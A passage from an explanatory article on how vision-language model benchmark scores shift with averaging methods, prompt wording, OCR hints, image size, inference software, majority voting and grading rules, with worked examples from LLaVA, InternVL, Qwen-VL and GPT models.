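Papers can also differ in how they combine results from the same benchmark. DynaMath presents each mathematics problem in several variants. The InternVL3.5 report lists 60.9 for GPT-5 under the "worst case" rule, which gives credit only if a model solves every variant. The Qwen3-VL report lists 85.4 for the same model but does not state its rule. That figure is probably the average over all variants, although the two teams may also have run GPT-5 with different settings.

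ChartQA's two halves are the same size, so the mean of their scores equals the percentage right over the whole test. This isn't true of SEED-Bench, where most of the questions are about images and the rest are about videos. InternVL 1.5 got 76.0% of the image questions and 47.3% of the video questions right. Its overall score is 70.0%, but a simple mean of the two parts would be 61.6%. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 reports only the image score.

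### What an average hides

Benchmark scores are hard to average because they use different units. In the Qwen3-VL report's table, OCRBench is scored out of 1,000 and MM-MT-Bench, a conversation test, out of 10. OmniDocBench measures errors in copying out documents, so a lower number is better. The report sensibly gives no overall average.

Averaging raw scores can put the wrong model ahead when benchmarks use different scales. Across the eight columns reported by Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averages 267 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, with half a billion parameters, averages 233. LLaVA-1.5 leads only because it scored 1,859 on MME and the smaller model scored 1,478. Dividing the MME scores by 28 to put them on a 100-point scale reverses the order, with averages of 43.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 55.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Zhang and colleagues call plain averaging "not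 reasonable" and convert every benchmark to that scale first.

Converting scores to a common scale doesn't give benchmarks equal influence on an average, because influence also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The 2-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models score 93.3 and 97.1 on DocVQA, but 53.4 and 78.7 on MMMU. An average of the two benchmarks would rank these models mostly by MMMU.

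A single benchmark can also determine which model leads when their averages are close. The InternVL3.5 report gives its largest model 74.1 on "general" tasks and GPT-5 74.0, and reasonably describes the scores as similar. The average covers 13 benchmarks, including four on video. Without OCRBench, GPT-5 would lead by 73.4 to 72.8. Removing any one of MM-Vet, WildVision, MVBench or MTVQA instead would also put GPT-5 ahead. On the report's reasoning benchmarks, GPT-5 leads by 74.3 to 67.1 and would still lead if any one benchmark were removed.

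Counting wins avoids the problem of units but ignores the size of each gap. Of the 18 wins that *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five are by less than one point, including 95.0 to 94.9 on DocVQA. The LLaVA model wins five of the six reasoning comparisons, but its average across them is only 0.3 points higher because it trails by 7.6 points on the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside the image.

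The 27 rows also include two versions each of MMBench, MME-RealWorld, MMMU-Pro and AI2D. Averaging each pair leaves 23 benchmarks and 15 wins, about the same proportion as before, so counting these four benchmarks twice did not inflate this claim.

### Weaknesses that older tests exposed

Researchers who all report similar benchmarks can miss the same weaknesses in their models. To look for such weaknesses, Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation*, tested newer models on four datasets designed between 2017 and 2019 to fix known faults in tests such as VQAv2. They argue that the popular datasets lump together questions that need different skills and let models guess answers from the wording of a question.

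TallyQA separates simple counting ("How many giraffes are there?") from questions that also require a judgement about each object ("How many giraffes are sitting down?"). DVQA uses computer-generated bar charts with arbitrary labels, so general knowledge helps little. TDIUC divides its questions into 12 types, including "absurd" ones about things that are not in the picture. VQDv1 requires the model to draw a box around every object that fits a description, which may mean several boxes or none. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of matching objects that the model found.

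Lu and colleagues tested 12 models. The results for five of them show how uneven the abilities were:

| Model | TallyQA, simple | TallyQA, complex | DVQA | TDIUC, position | TDIUC, absurd | VQDv1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 75.5 | 64.1 | 23.1 | 36.8 | 51.5 | 25.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 79.8 | 67.9 | 74.1† | 41.7 | 68.1 | 27.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 83.7† | 73.0† | 82.8† | 53.9 | 72.3 | 17.5 |
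| Qwen-VL | 62.2 | 41.5 | 89.3† | 38.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 37.5 | 99.5 | 25.3 |

† The developers reportedly trained the model on this dataset.

The counting results are the most convincing. Every model did worse on the complex questions than on the simple ones, even though the answers to both are just numbers. Even LLaVA-OneVision, which had trained on TallyQA, scored almost 11 points lower on them. Accuracy also fell as the number of objects grew, to below 30% when the right answer was four or more. A single VQAv2 score would not show this, because most of its counting questions are simple.

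The DVQA scores are a weaker measure of general ability because they largely depend on whether a model trained on DVQA. The three models in the table that had trained on it scored between 74 and 89, while LLaVA, which had not, scored 23. LLaVA's low score is consistent with its 18.2% on ChartQA. But the harness results had already shown this weakness by then, so only readers who had seen just the older benchmarks would have learned of it from DVQA.

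Some of the very low scores may also come from answers in the wrong format. Qwen-VL's 1.9 on VQDv1 is suspicious because its developers trained it to draw boxes. CogVLM, another open model, got 82% on TDIUC's object recognition questions but exactly 0% on its activity questions, and that 0% is hard to believe as a measure of vision.

TDIUC also shows that the way a benchmark averages its scores can change which model wins. GPT-4o beats LLaVA-OneVision 78.3 to 69.8 when every question counts equally, but loses 67.1 to 73.2 when every question type counts equally. GPT-4o got only 28.0% on sentiment questions, which are a small share of the questions but one of the 12 types, so that score lowers the second average more.

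### Innocent omissions and selective reporting

One reason papers report different benchmarks is that running all of them takes a lot of work and computing. *UniBench*, by Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, observes that developers therefore test many new models on only a subset, which leaves blind spots. To look for these, the researchers ran 59 models on 53 benchmarks. All 59 did worse at recognizing handwritten digits than a simple two-layer network, on a decades-old test that few people would have thought to include. The models were of an older kind that matches images with captions and doesn't write answers, so their scores don't carry over to LLaVA, but the point about blind spots does.

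Developers also drop benchmarks that no longer separate models. Hugging Face's *Vision Language Models (Better, faster, stronger)* notes that benchmarks saturated as models grew. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, for example, leaves POPE out of its main comparison but uses it to compare image encoders, where all 12 configurations scored between 88.4 and 89.3. The same configurations ranged from 47.3 to 73.3 on OCRBench. POPE would have added almost nothing to the main table. Saturation wouldn't explain why TextVQA is also missing from that table, since its scores in the encoder comparison ranged from 59.4 to 73.8.

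A third ordinary reason is intended use. A team that builds a model for documents has little need to test it on everyday photographs. We would expect lower scores on the omitted benchmarks under either this explanation or selective reporting, so a low score found later can't distinguish them. The paper's claims can help to do so. Omitting chart benchmarks is reasonable in a paper about a model for everyday photographs, but much less so in one that claims the best overall performance.

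Computation is unlikely to explain why LLaVA-1.5 didn't report ChartQA, because its test split is far smaller than that of VQAv2, which the developers did use. A score of 18.2% also rules out saturation. The model's intended use is a plausible explanation, since it shrank images to 336 pixels a side and had trained mainly on photographs. There is no evidence that the developers ran ChartQA and withheld the result, but "state of the art on 11 of 12 benchmarks" gave readers too broad an impression of the model's abilities.

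Better evidence of selection would be a benchmark that a team reported for its previous model but dropped when the new one did worse, or evaluation logs containing results left out of the paper. Evidence against selection would be a list that the team fixed before testing, or that someone else chose, like the eight benchmarks on the OpenVLM Leaderboard. Published losses are also evidence against it. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 paper reports nine losses for its larger model, and the InternVL3.5 paper acknowledges a weakness on HallusionBench, where its largest model scored 57.3 and GPT-5 scored 65.2.

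It is unclear why *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* omits results on CharXiv's reasoning questions. The model is public, so anyone can run those questions and check whether it does worse on them than its rivals, but only the developers' logs could show whether they knew of any such gap.

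## How much do the prompt, the image input and the inference settings change a score?

Two papers can test a model on the same benchmark questions under different conditions. The evaluator chooses the words around the question, any extra text, the image size and the software that runs the model. Some of these choices move a score by less than a point, and others by more than ten. The choices that affect models unequally distort rankings most, since a setting that lowered every model's score by five points would leave the order unchanged.

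### The format prompt

LLaVA-1.5's developers added one sentence to short-answer questions: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." In their example, the model is asked the colour of a man's shirt and replies "Yellow" with this instruction and "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" without it. Both answers are right, but exact match would reject the full sentence.

The format sentence also solved a training problem. Liu and colleagues wanted one model that could hold a conversation and also answer benchmark questions in a word. InstructBLIP had been trained on both kinds of example, but with prompts such as "Q: … A: …", which don't specify how long the answer should be. When a user asked it whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes". LLaVA-1.5 was trained on short answers paired with the format sentence, so it learned to keep its answers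 short when the prompt included that sentence.

Adding the format prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MME perception score from 1,197.0 to 1,323.8 out of 2,000, but its GQA score barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.8%. The model had already trained on VQAv2, whose short answers resemble GQA's, so it had probably learned that form without the prompt. MME requires a plain yes or no, which is less common in ordinary conversation. These scores come from separately trained models, so they show the effect of using the prompt in both training and testing. Adding it only when testing a finished model could have a different effect.

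A format prompt can also give away part of the answer. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and some can't be answered because the photograph is too unclear. LLaVA-1.5's prompt tells the model to reply "Unanswerable" when the picture doesn't contain enough information. A model without that instruction might reply "I can't tell" and get no credit for the same judgement. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.6% on VizWiz, and the InstructBLIP of the same size scored 33.4%. If InstructBLIP's prompt did not include the word "Unanswerable", some of that 20-point gap may come from the prompt rather than from better vision.

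### Rewording the question

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 11 changes to the question or the image. It used MMBench and six small datasets in which the model compares two pictures. For three of the changes, a language model rewrote each question without changing its meaning. "Which animal has longer fur?" became an instruction ("State which animal has longer fur"), a shorter question ("Which fur is longer?") or a wordier one ("In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?").

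Guessing is easier on some of these datasets than on others, so they rescaled the accuracies. For a model that does at least as well as chance, the formula is:

calibrated accuracy = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it got everything right. The average over all models and datasets was 0.49 for the original questions, 0.46 for instructions, 0.45 for shorter questions and 0.42 for wordier ones. On a test with two options, 0.49 corresponds to 74.5% right and 0.42 to 71%. On MMBench, the wordier questions lowered scores by about three points. So rewording a prompt without changing its meaning typically lowers a score by a few points, about the same as the gap between neighbouring models in many tables.

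Individual answers change more than the averages show. On the six two-picture datasets, rewording questions as instructions changed roughly 12% of the answers but lowered accuracy by only about two points, because some of the changes corrected mistakes.

Other changes in the study altered the right answer, for example by asking which animal has shorter fur. Calibrated accuracy fell to 0.24 when questions used such opposites. This shows that models misunderstand some questions, but a different choice of prompt would not necessarily lower a published score by the same amount.

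*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models with 61 prompts on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and a video benchmark, varying the instructions and layout while keeping the question and options fixed. The variations included spelling mistakes, machine-readable layouts such as JSON, threats of a penalty, the promise of a $100 tip, and instructions to play a role. The baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly", which is almost word for word the format prompt that LLaVA-1.5 uses for multiple-choice questions.

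Sloppy writing in the prompt made little difference. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, the prompt "Ansr with the optin lttr from the givn choics direly" changed GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 53.7%. LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters scored between about 41.5% and 44.2% with almost every prompt tested. A much smaller model, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 38.1% with its best prompt and 19.4% when the prompt cast it as a seasoned politician. Random guessing would get about 25%, so many of its replies in that role probably contained no usable option letter.

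These differences are too large to be random. When Ismithdeen and colleagues ran the open models three times on MMStar, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points.

### Text hints in TextVQA

TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, along with the text that Rosetta, a text-recognition program, extracted from each picture. According to InternVL's evaluation guide, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP received this extracted text in the prompt, while InternVL 1.5 did not. A model given this text can sometimes copy the answer from its prompt without reading the sign or label in the image.

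*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) points out that neither the LLaVA-1.5 paper nor its supplement mentions the hints, which the developers explained only in reply to a question on the project's code page. The published format prompt for TextVQA is the same sentence as for VQAv2, so it gives no sign of them either. The hints can carry over into later projects unnoticed. For example, TinyLLaVA Factory's *Evaluation* guide lists a TextVQA question file from LLaVA whose name ends in "ocr" (optical character recognition), but its instructions contain no other sign of the hints.

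*MLLMs Know Where to Look* treats the score without hints as the better measure of perception, and reports that LLaVA-1.5 scores lower without them. With hints, the model scored 59.8% in the re-run, close to the 58.2% and 61.3% that its developers reported for its two sizes.

Two other projects measured how much such hints affect scores. *LLaVA-Read* (2024) describes a model designed to always receive text from an OCR program. On the text recognition part of OCRBench, it got 220 of 300 questions right with that text and 194 without it, a drop of almost nine percentage points. The 300 questions cover six kinds of text, and one kind accounted for 19 of the 26 lost answers. Removing the program lowered scores more on tasks that required answering questions about the text.

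*Cobra* (2024) found that the position of the OCR hints matters too. Putting them before the question raised TextVQA accuracy by over 10%, but putting them after it, as LLaVA does by default, made most versions of the model less accurate than they were without hints. Cobra's developers attribute this to Mamba, the network it is built on, which reads its input in order and keeps a running summary. LLaVA's language model can look back at any earlier word, so it may be less sensitive to the order. Even so, repeating a test requires knowing where the OCR text was placed, not just that it was used.

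The hints affect some comparisons more than others. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both had them on TextVQA, so LLaVA-1.5's lead (61.3% to 50.7%) is fair in this respect. InternVL 1.5 scored 80.6% without hints, 19 points above the larger version of LLaVA-1.5. The mismatch favored LLaVA-1.5, so it can't explain InternVL 1.5's lead and may have reduced it.

### Image size, markers and compression

Small images lower scores most when the answer depends on small text. *DocVLM* (2025) limited the input to 448 by 448 pixels and reports DocVQA scores of 84.4% for Qwen2-VL and 56.0% for InternVL2. Adding a component that reads the text separately and passes it on in compressed form raised the scores to 91.2% and 86.6%, which narrowed the gap from 28 points to less than five. Most of InternVL2's deficit therefore seems to come from pages it couldn't read at that size. The earlier InternVL 1.5 scored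 90.5% on DocVQA's validation questions when it could use up to 18 image tiles.

For other benchmarks, more pixels bring smaller gains or none. LLaVA-1.5-HD cuts a larger image into tiles and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture so that the model also sees the overall scene. Liu and colleagues compared it with the ordinary 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Benchmark | 336 pixels a side | 448 pixels a side |
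|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| MM-Vet | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| VQAv2 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| TextVQA | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| ScienceQA, questions with an image | 71.6 | 71.0 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| MME perception (points out of 2,000) | 1,531.3 | 1,500.1 |

TextVQA rose by only 1.2 points, though it might have been expected to gain the most, possibly because the hints had already supplied much of the text. The two columns are for separately trained models, so the differences aren't purely due to image size.

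Higher image resolution can have uneven effects, even on tests of reading. *OCRBench v2* (2025) reports a 4.1% improvement when the input went from 448 to 896 pixels. LLaVA-Read's total score on text recognition rose from 206 in its 336-pixel version to 220 in its 1,024-pixel version, but its score on one kind of text rose from 24 to 47 while its score on another fell from 34 to 18.

Changes that a person would hardly notice can matter as well. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) examines tests with questions about marked places in an image. In one task from the benchmark BLINK, the model must pick which of two labelled points is closer to the camera. InternVL3-8B scored 76.5% with the default small red circles and came fourth of nine models. With squares, it scored 63.5% and came eighth. With larger label text, it scored 77.6% and came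 third, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rise to third place reflects only a small change in scores. All the scores in that comparison are consistent with a test of 85 questions, on which InternVL3-8B would have gained one right answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lost one. The fall to eighth reflects a larger change, corresponding to 11 more wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues also saved the images at different levels of JPEG compression, which shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, choosing levels that are hard for a person to tell apart. The models' ranking changed considerably on the BLINK task, while on MME only one pair of models swapped places. Compression is therefore a poor explanation for a surprising result on a general benchmark, but a plausible one when the models' scores are close and the answer depends on exact positions. Feng and colleagues recommend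 that evaluators fix and report the compression level, image resolution and numerical precision (how many bits the software uses for each number).

### The software that runs the model

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and generates its replies. Before the model generates a reply, a template puts the user's message into the format used in training, with markers for where the message begins and where the reply should start. With the wrong template, the model still produces fluent text, but its input is of a kind that was rare or absent in training, so its score may drop without any error message.

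In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a thread on the user forum for the inference engine vLLM, a user reports that InternVL3 read text significantly worse in vLLM than in another engine, LMDeploy, with settings as similar as possible. The forum's automated assistant replied that a wrong template, which the model's developers had since corrected, had caused the same problem in earlier reports. But the user had already checked the template, a later reply confirmed that it was the corrected version, and the thread ends without an explanation.

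It also gives no scores, so it is weak evidence of how large such faults are, but it does show that a careful user can match every visible setting and still get a different result. Someone who re-runs a model and gets a low score should try the developers' recommended engine before concluding that the published score was too high.

### Reasoning, voting and tools

Many format prompts ask for the answer alone, which makes scoring easy but stops the model from working through the problem in writing. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that first writes down the bar heights in a chart can use them to work out the answer.

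*Promptception* shows how much this matters for some models and how little for others. These are scores on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly with the option letter | 53.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 43.1 |
| End with a line that gives the letter | 66.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| Highest-scoring step-by-step prompt for GPT-4o | 68.0 | 65.1 | 55.8 | 42.3 |
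| Act as a careless student | 39.6 | 18.3 | 54.7 | 43.1 |

The second prompt specifies only the last line of the reply. It doesn't mention reasoning, but the model can write anything before that line. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 12.7 points higher and InternVL2.5-38B scored 1.6 points lower, which turned a six-point lead for InternVL into an eight-point lead for GPT-4o.

The step-by-step results need more caution. Ismithdeen and colleagues worded the request for the final letter differently for open and commercial models. One of their printed step-by-step prompts also includes an instruction to respond only with the letter, which contradicts the request for step-by-step reasoning. The second row is better evidence because every model received the same instruction.

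The last row shows that a model can be sensitive to prompts because it follows instructions. When the prompt described a student who makes frequent mistakes, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below chance, while LLaVA-OneVision got exactly the same score as with the baseline prompt. LLaVA-OneVision's stability does not seem to be an advantage here.

Many newer models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, and some let the user choose a level of reasoning effort. A higher level allows more tokens of reasoning, which takes longer and costs more. The Qwen3-VL report labels its rivals' scores with these settings, listing GPT-5 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.1 in thinking mode. The labels are useful, but they refer to each company's own settings and don't mean that the two models used the same amount of computation.

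Majority voting is another way to use extra computation. The evaluator samples many replies to the same question and scores only the most common answer. Suppose a model answers the library question from the first section 32 times and writes "6", the right answer, in 14 replies, "5" in 10 and other numbers in the rest. A single reply would be right 44% of the time, but the vote gives the right answer. If "5" had been the most common answer, the vote would have been wrong even though some single replies were right. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model's most frequent answer is right, and it takes more computation than scoring a single reply.

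In an early example, Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models gave Gemini Ultra a record score of 62.4% on MMMU, more than five points above the previous best, GPT-4V's 56.8%. Gemini Ultra's score came from voting over 32 samples per question, while GPT-4V's came from a single reply. With one reply per question, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, a lead of 2.6 points. The report's results table included both Gemini scores, but its headline claim used the higher one.

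Giving a model tools changes what is being measured even more. The model can then enlarge part of an image, or write and run a short program to do the arithmetic in a chart question. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* uses a model's own attention (the weights that show which parts of the input it is drawing on) to choose a region of the image, then supplies an enlarged crop along with the full image. This cropping alone raised LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score with hints from 59.8% to 63.95%, without retraining.

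A score obtained with tools fairly measures a product that includes them. It is harder to interpret as a measure of the model's own vision because, as with the TextVQA hints, a separate program may have done the reading or the calculation. Comparing one model with tools to another without them mixes the performance of a product with the visual ability of a model.

### One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each?

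Evaluators disagree about how to choose prompts when models respond to them so differently. Mistral, for example, tested Pixtral 12B and its rivals with the same prompts, which keeps developers from tuning the test to their own model. Ismithdeen and colleagues complain that developers often report best-case scores from carefully selected prompts, which hides how the model performs with ordinary ones. Trying 61 prompts on the test questions and keeping the highest score also rewards luck, and a team that tries fifty prompts on its own model and only two on a rival gives its own model an advantage.

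The case for separate prompts is that the same prompt can suit one model better than another. A request for only the option letter resembles what LLaVA models saw in training, but it keeps GPT-4o from reasoning before it answers. Someone using GPT-4o for college-level problems would not impose that restriction. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) makes a related case with six language models tested on text questions. Giving each model its best prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks, though OpenAI's o3 Mini remained first overall.

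It helps to ask first whether the choice affects the ranking at all. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), also about language models, measures two things separately: how far each model's score varies across prompts, and how well the rankings under different prompts agree. If the scores vary but the rankings agree, a common prompt does little harm to a comparison. On MMMU-Pro, the rankings don't agree:

| Rule for choosing the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
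|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline prompt for all | 53.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Average over prompts, without the extremes | 57.8 | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| The best prompt for each | 68.0 | 65.9 | 59.9 |

The middle row shows the compromise that Ismithdeen and colleagues propose. They drop the highest and lowest 10% of each model's scores and average the rest, so that no single prompt decides the result. The three models then score almost the same. But for GPT-4o, this drops the five highest scores, which come from the four step-by-step prompts and the one that specifies only the last line. Most of the remaining prompts discourage reasoning. A collection with more reasoning prompts would have put GPT-4o ahead, so the average depends on which prompts the researchers happened to include.

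Using one prompt for all models has the same problem, except that the evaluator chooses the prompt instead of the developers. "Answer directly with the letter" and "end with a line that gives the letter" are both reasonable instructions, and they produce opposite winners.

Comparing models using the best prompt for each is more relevant to someone deciding which model to use, as long as the evaluators choose the prompts on separate validation questions and put the same effort into every model. A common prompt is better for testing a change to a single model, such as adding new training data to LLaVA-1.5, because both versions are likely to respond to the prompt in much the same way.

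## How much does the grading rule change a score?

For short answers, switching from a strict grading rule to a lenient one often adds five to ten points. For free text, switching to another judge model can change the score just as much. Some of the biggest apparent disagreements arise because two teams used the same benchmark name for different totals.

### The main formulas

Exact match is the simplest rule:

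score = 1 if the reply equals the reference, otherwise 0

Most programs first convert both texts to lower case and remove punctuation, so "Yellow." matches "yellow".

VQAv2's rule gives partial credit for answers that only a few of its ten annotators chose:

VQA accuracy = the smaller of 1 and (number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3)

Suppose eight people call a shirt "blue" and two call it "navy". A model that answers "blue" gets 1, and one that answers "navy" gets 0.67. The official program is slightly stricter. It leaves out each person in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results, which gives "navy" 0.6. A VQAv2 score is therefore not quite the percentage of questions a model got right. If the ten people disagree enough, no answer to that question can earn full credit.

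ChartQA's rule with the 5% tolerance is called relaxed accuracy:

score = 1 if |reply − reference| ÷ |reference| ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0

A model that misreads the library chart's bar of 10,400 as 9,900 gets full credit if the question asks for the height of that bar, because the answer is 4.8% off. If the question asks how many libraries lent more than 10,000 books, the same misreading produces "5" instead of "6", which is 17% off and scores 0.

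DocVQA uses average normalized Levenshtein similarity, or ANLS, which tolerates small spelling mistakes. It starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

ANLS is the average score over all questions. A reply scores 0 if its edit distance from the correct answer is at least half the length of the longer string. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by that length. If an invoice total is "$1,250.00" and the model replies "$1,280.00", one of nine characters is wrong, so the reply scores 0.89. The reply "The total is $1,250.00" scores 0 because 13 of its 22 characters are extra. The rule suits misread names, but here the wrong amount scores higher than the correct one.

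Papers often report F1 for POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present for which the model said yes. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

InternVL's developers publish the counts behind their scores on the hardest of POPE's three sets, where the absent objects asked about often appear alongside those in the picture. InternVL 1.5 correctly said yes 1,227 times, wrongly said yes 82 times and missed 273 objects. Its precision was 93.7% and its recall 81.8%, which gives an F1 of 87.4%. Its accuracy was 88.2%, so choosing accuracy over F1 hardly changes this model's score. The choice matters more for a model biased towards one answer. Half the questions in this set have the answer yes, so a model that always says yes would get 50% accuracy but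 an F1 of 66.7%.

### LLaVA-1.5's two MME scores

MME counts points. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, paired every image with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The score for a subtask adds two percentages:

subtask score = % of questions right + % of images with both questions right

Each of MME's 14 subtasks has a maximum score of 200. Ten test perception, such as counting objects or recognizing landmarks, and four test cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. Perception is therefore worth up to 2,000 of the 2,800 points and cognition up to 800.

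The object-existence subtask has 60 questions, two for each of 30 images. A model that makes one mistake gets 98.3% of the questions and 96.7% of the pairs right, for a score of 195. Flipping a coin would score about 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 1,050 in total. A total of 1,400 is half of the maximum but not far above guessing.

On the MME benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 1,510.7 points in the paper by its developers, Liu and colleagues, and 1,859.0 in the results that Zhang and colleagues published with LMMs-Eval. The two figures cover different parts of the test, so the 348-point difference does not show that an attempt to reproduce the score failed. Liu and colleagues call their benchmark "MME-Perception". Zhang and colleagues label their column only "MME", but their list of datasets includes both cognition and perception, and several models in that column score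 more than 2,000 points, the maximum for perception alone.

The 13-billion-parameter version allows a more direct check. Its developers report 1,531.3 for perception. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) lists the model's four cognition scores under default settings, which add up to 295.4. The combined total is 1,826.7, about eight points above the 1,818.3 that Zhang and colleagues got. That gap is small for this test, since changing the sampling temperature alone raised the cognition total to 428.9. So the two LLaVA-1.5 figures don't contradict each other.

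Leaving out cognition can still change which model wins. The table combines these scores with those that Fu and colleagues list for GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat:

| Model | Perception | Cognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 1,531.3 | 295.4 | 1,826.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1,487.6 | 360.7 | 1,848.3 |
| GPT-4V | 1,409.4 | 517.1 | 1,926.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 is first on perception and last on the total. Neither ranking is wrong, but a paper that reports only perception favours LLaVA-1.5.

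Recent work still labels MME scores ambiguously. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports "the overall MME score" without giving the maximum. A score above 2,000 must include cognition, but a lower one could cover perception alone or both. The half-billion-parameter model in *VisionPsy-Nano* scores 1,541 with cognition included, compared with 1,859 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the same basis. LLaVA-1.5's score of 1,510.7 covers only perception, so comparing it with 1,541 would wrongly put the smaller model ahead.

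### Option probabilities and written letters

Multiple-choice scores can depend on whether the evaluator reads the letter the model writes or looks up which option letter the model gives the highest probability. Suppose that after a question with four options, the model gives "B" a probability of 0.09 as the next token, "C" 0.05, "A" 0.02, "D" 0.01 and "The" 0.70. The probability method records B. A written reply would probably start with "The" and might describe the picture without naming a letter, in which case a strict scorer would mark it wrong.

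The probability method always produces an answer, so a model can't lose points for how it words its answer. The written reply is closer to what a user sees, and it lets the model reason before it answers. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal usable probabilities, in which case only the written reply can be graded.

When both methods work properly, they seem to give nearly the same result. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) found that they agreed on 97–100% of the trials where both were available. The probability method can fail badly, though, if the program looks up the wrong token. In one colour-naming test, the small model SmolVLM-2B scored between 16% and 30%, where guessing would get 16.7%, because the program checked the probability of "green" while the model was answering "Green" with a capital letter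 and a space in front, which is a different token. For LLaVA-1.5, the method could not work with numbered options because every number began with the same token, a space.

### What rotating the options does to guessing

When MMBench reorders the options, it asks a four-option question four times, with each option in a new position every time. The model gets credit only if it picks the right option in all four rounds. If its guesses are independent, the chance of passing is:

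guessing rate = (1 ÷ number of options) ^ (number of options)

A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4%, of answering a four-option question correctly in all four rounds, compared with 25% in a single round. The chance is 3.7% for three options over three rounds and 25% for two options over two rounds, so requiring a correct answer in every round helps much less on questions with few options.

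The calculation depends on the guesses being independent. Rotating the options removes the benefit of favouring a position. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because the right option is listed first in only one round. But a model can still benefit from guessing based on the wording. If it ignores the picture and picks the most plausible-sounding option, it will pick the same text in every round, and if that text is right for a quarter of the questions, it still scores 25%.

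Rotation also lowers the scores of models that are mostly right. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly in each round would pass all four only 66% of the time. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report a smaller typical drop of 10–20%, probably because models tend to get the same questions right or wrong in every round. An MMBench score with rotation therefore isn't comparable with one from a single round.

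### Fixed patterns or a language model

Searching a reply for fixed patterns takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses answers in an unexpected form. MMBench instead uses ChatGPT to match a reply to one of the options, according to *MM-LIMA* (2023). A language model handles unusual wording better, but it can match a reply to an option that the reply never clearly gave, and its behaviour may change with the next version.

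*VisionPsy-Nano* compares strict matching with grading by a language model, using five small models and five short-answer benchmarks. Every model scored higher on every benchmark when the language model graded its replies. The gains ranged from 1.6 to 11.4 points on ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA and TextVQA.

The gains were uneven. On InfoVQA, nanoVLM gained 11.0 points and LFM2.5-VL gained 5.6, which narrowed the gap between them from 8.3 points to 2.9. Strict matching made nanoVLM look much worse at reading infographics than it was, apparently because its answers are wordier. VisionPsy-Nano leads LFM2.5-VL on this benchmark by 49.8 to 48.9 under the lenient rule, but subtracting each model's gain leaves both at 43.3. On the other four benchmarks, VisionPsy-Nano leads under either rule.

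Zhang and colleagues report that on ScienceQA questions with an image, the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT scores 70.2% and the Mistral version 28.6%. The two versions were less than three points apart on average on the eight benchmarks compared earlier, so a difference in knowledge of school science is unlikely to explain this gap. The Mistral version probably gave answers in the wrong form, which is also the likely cause of Qwen-VL-Chat's 1.7% on RealWorldQA.

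### When the answer format hides what a model knows

Frontera Del Valle argues that some apparent limits on what models can see come from how the test reads their answers. The main experiment used 200 photographs from COCO. Each question named an object and asked for its position in a three-by-three grid. The model always answered with a number from 1 to 9, and only the descriptions of the positions varied. They were English phrases such as "top-left", pixel coordinates, or coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

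| Model | English phrases | Pixel coordinates | 0–999 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
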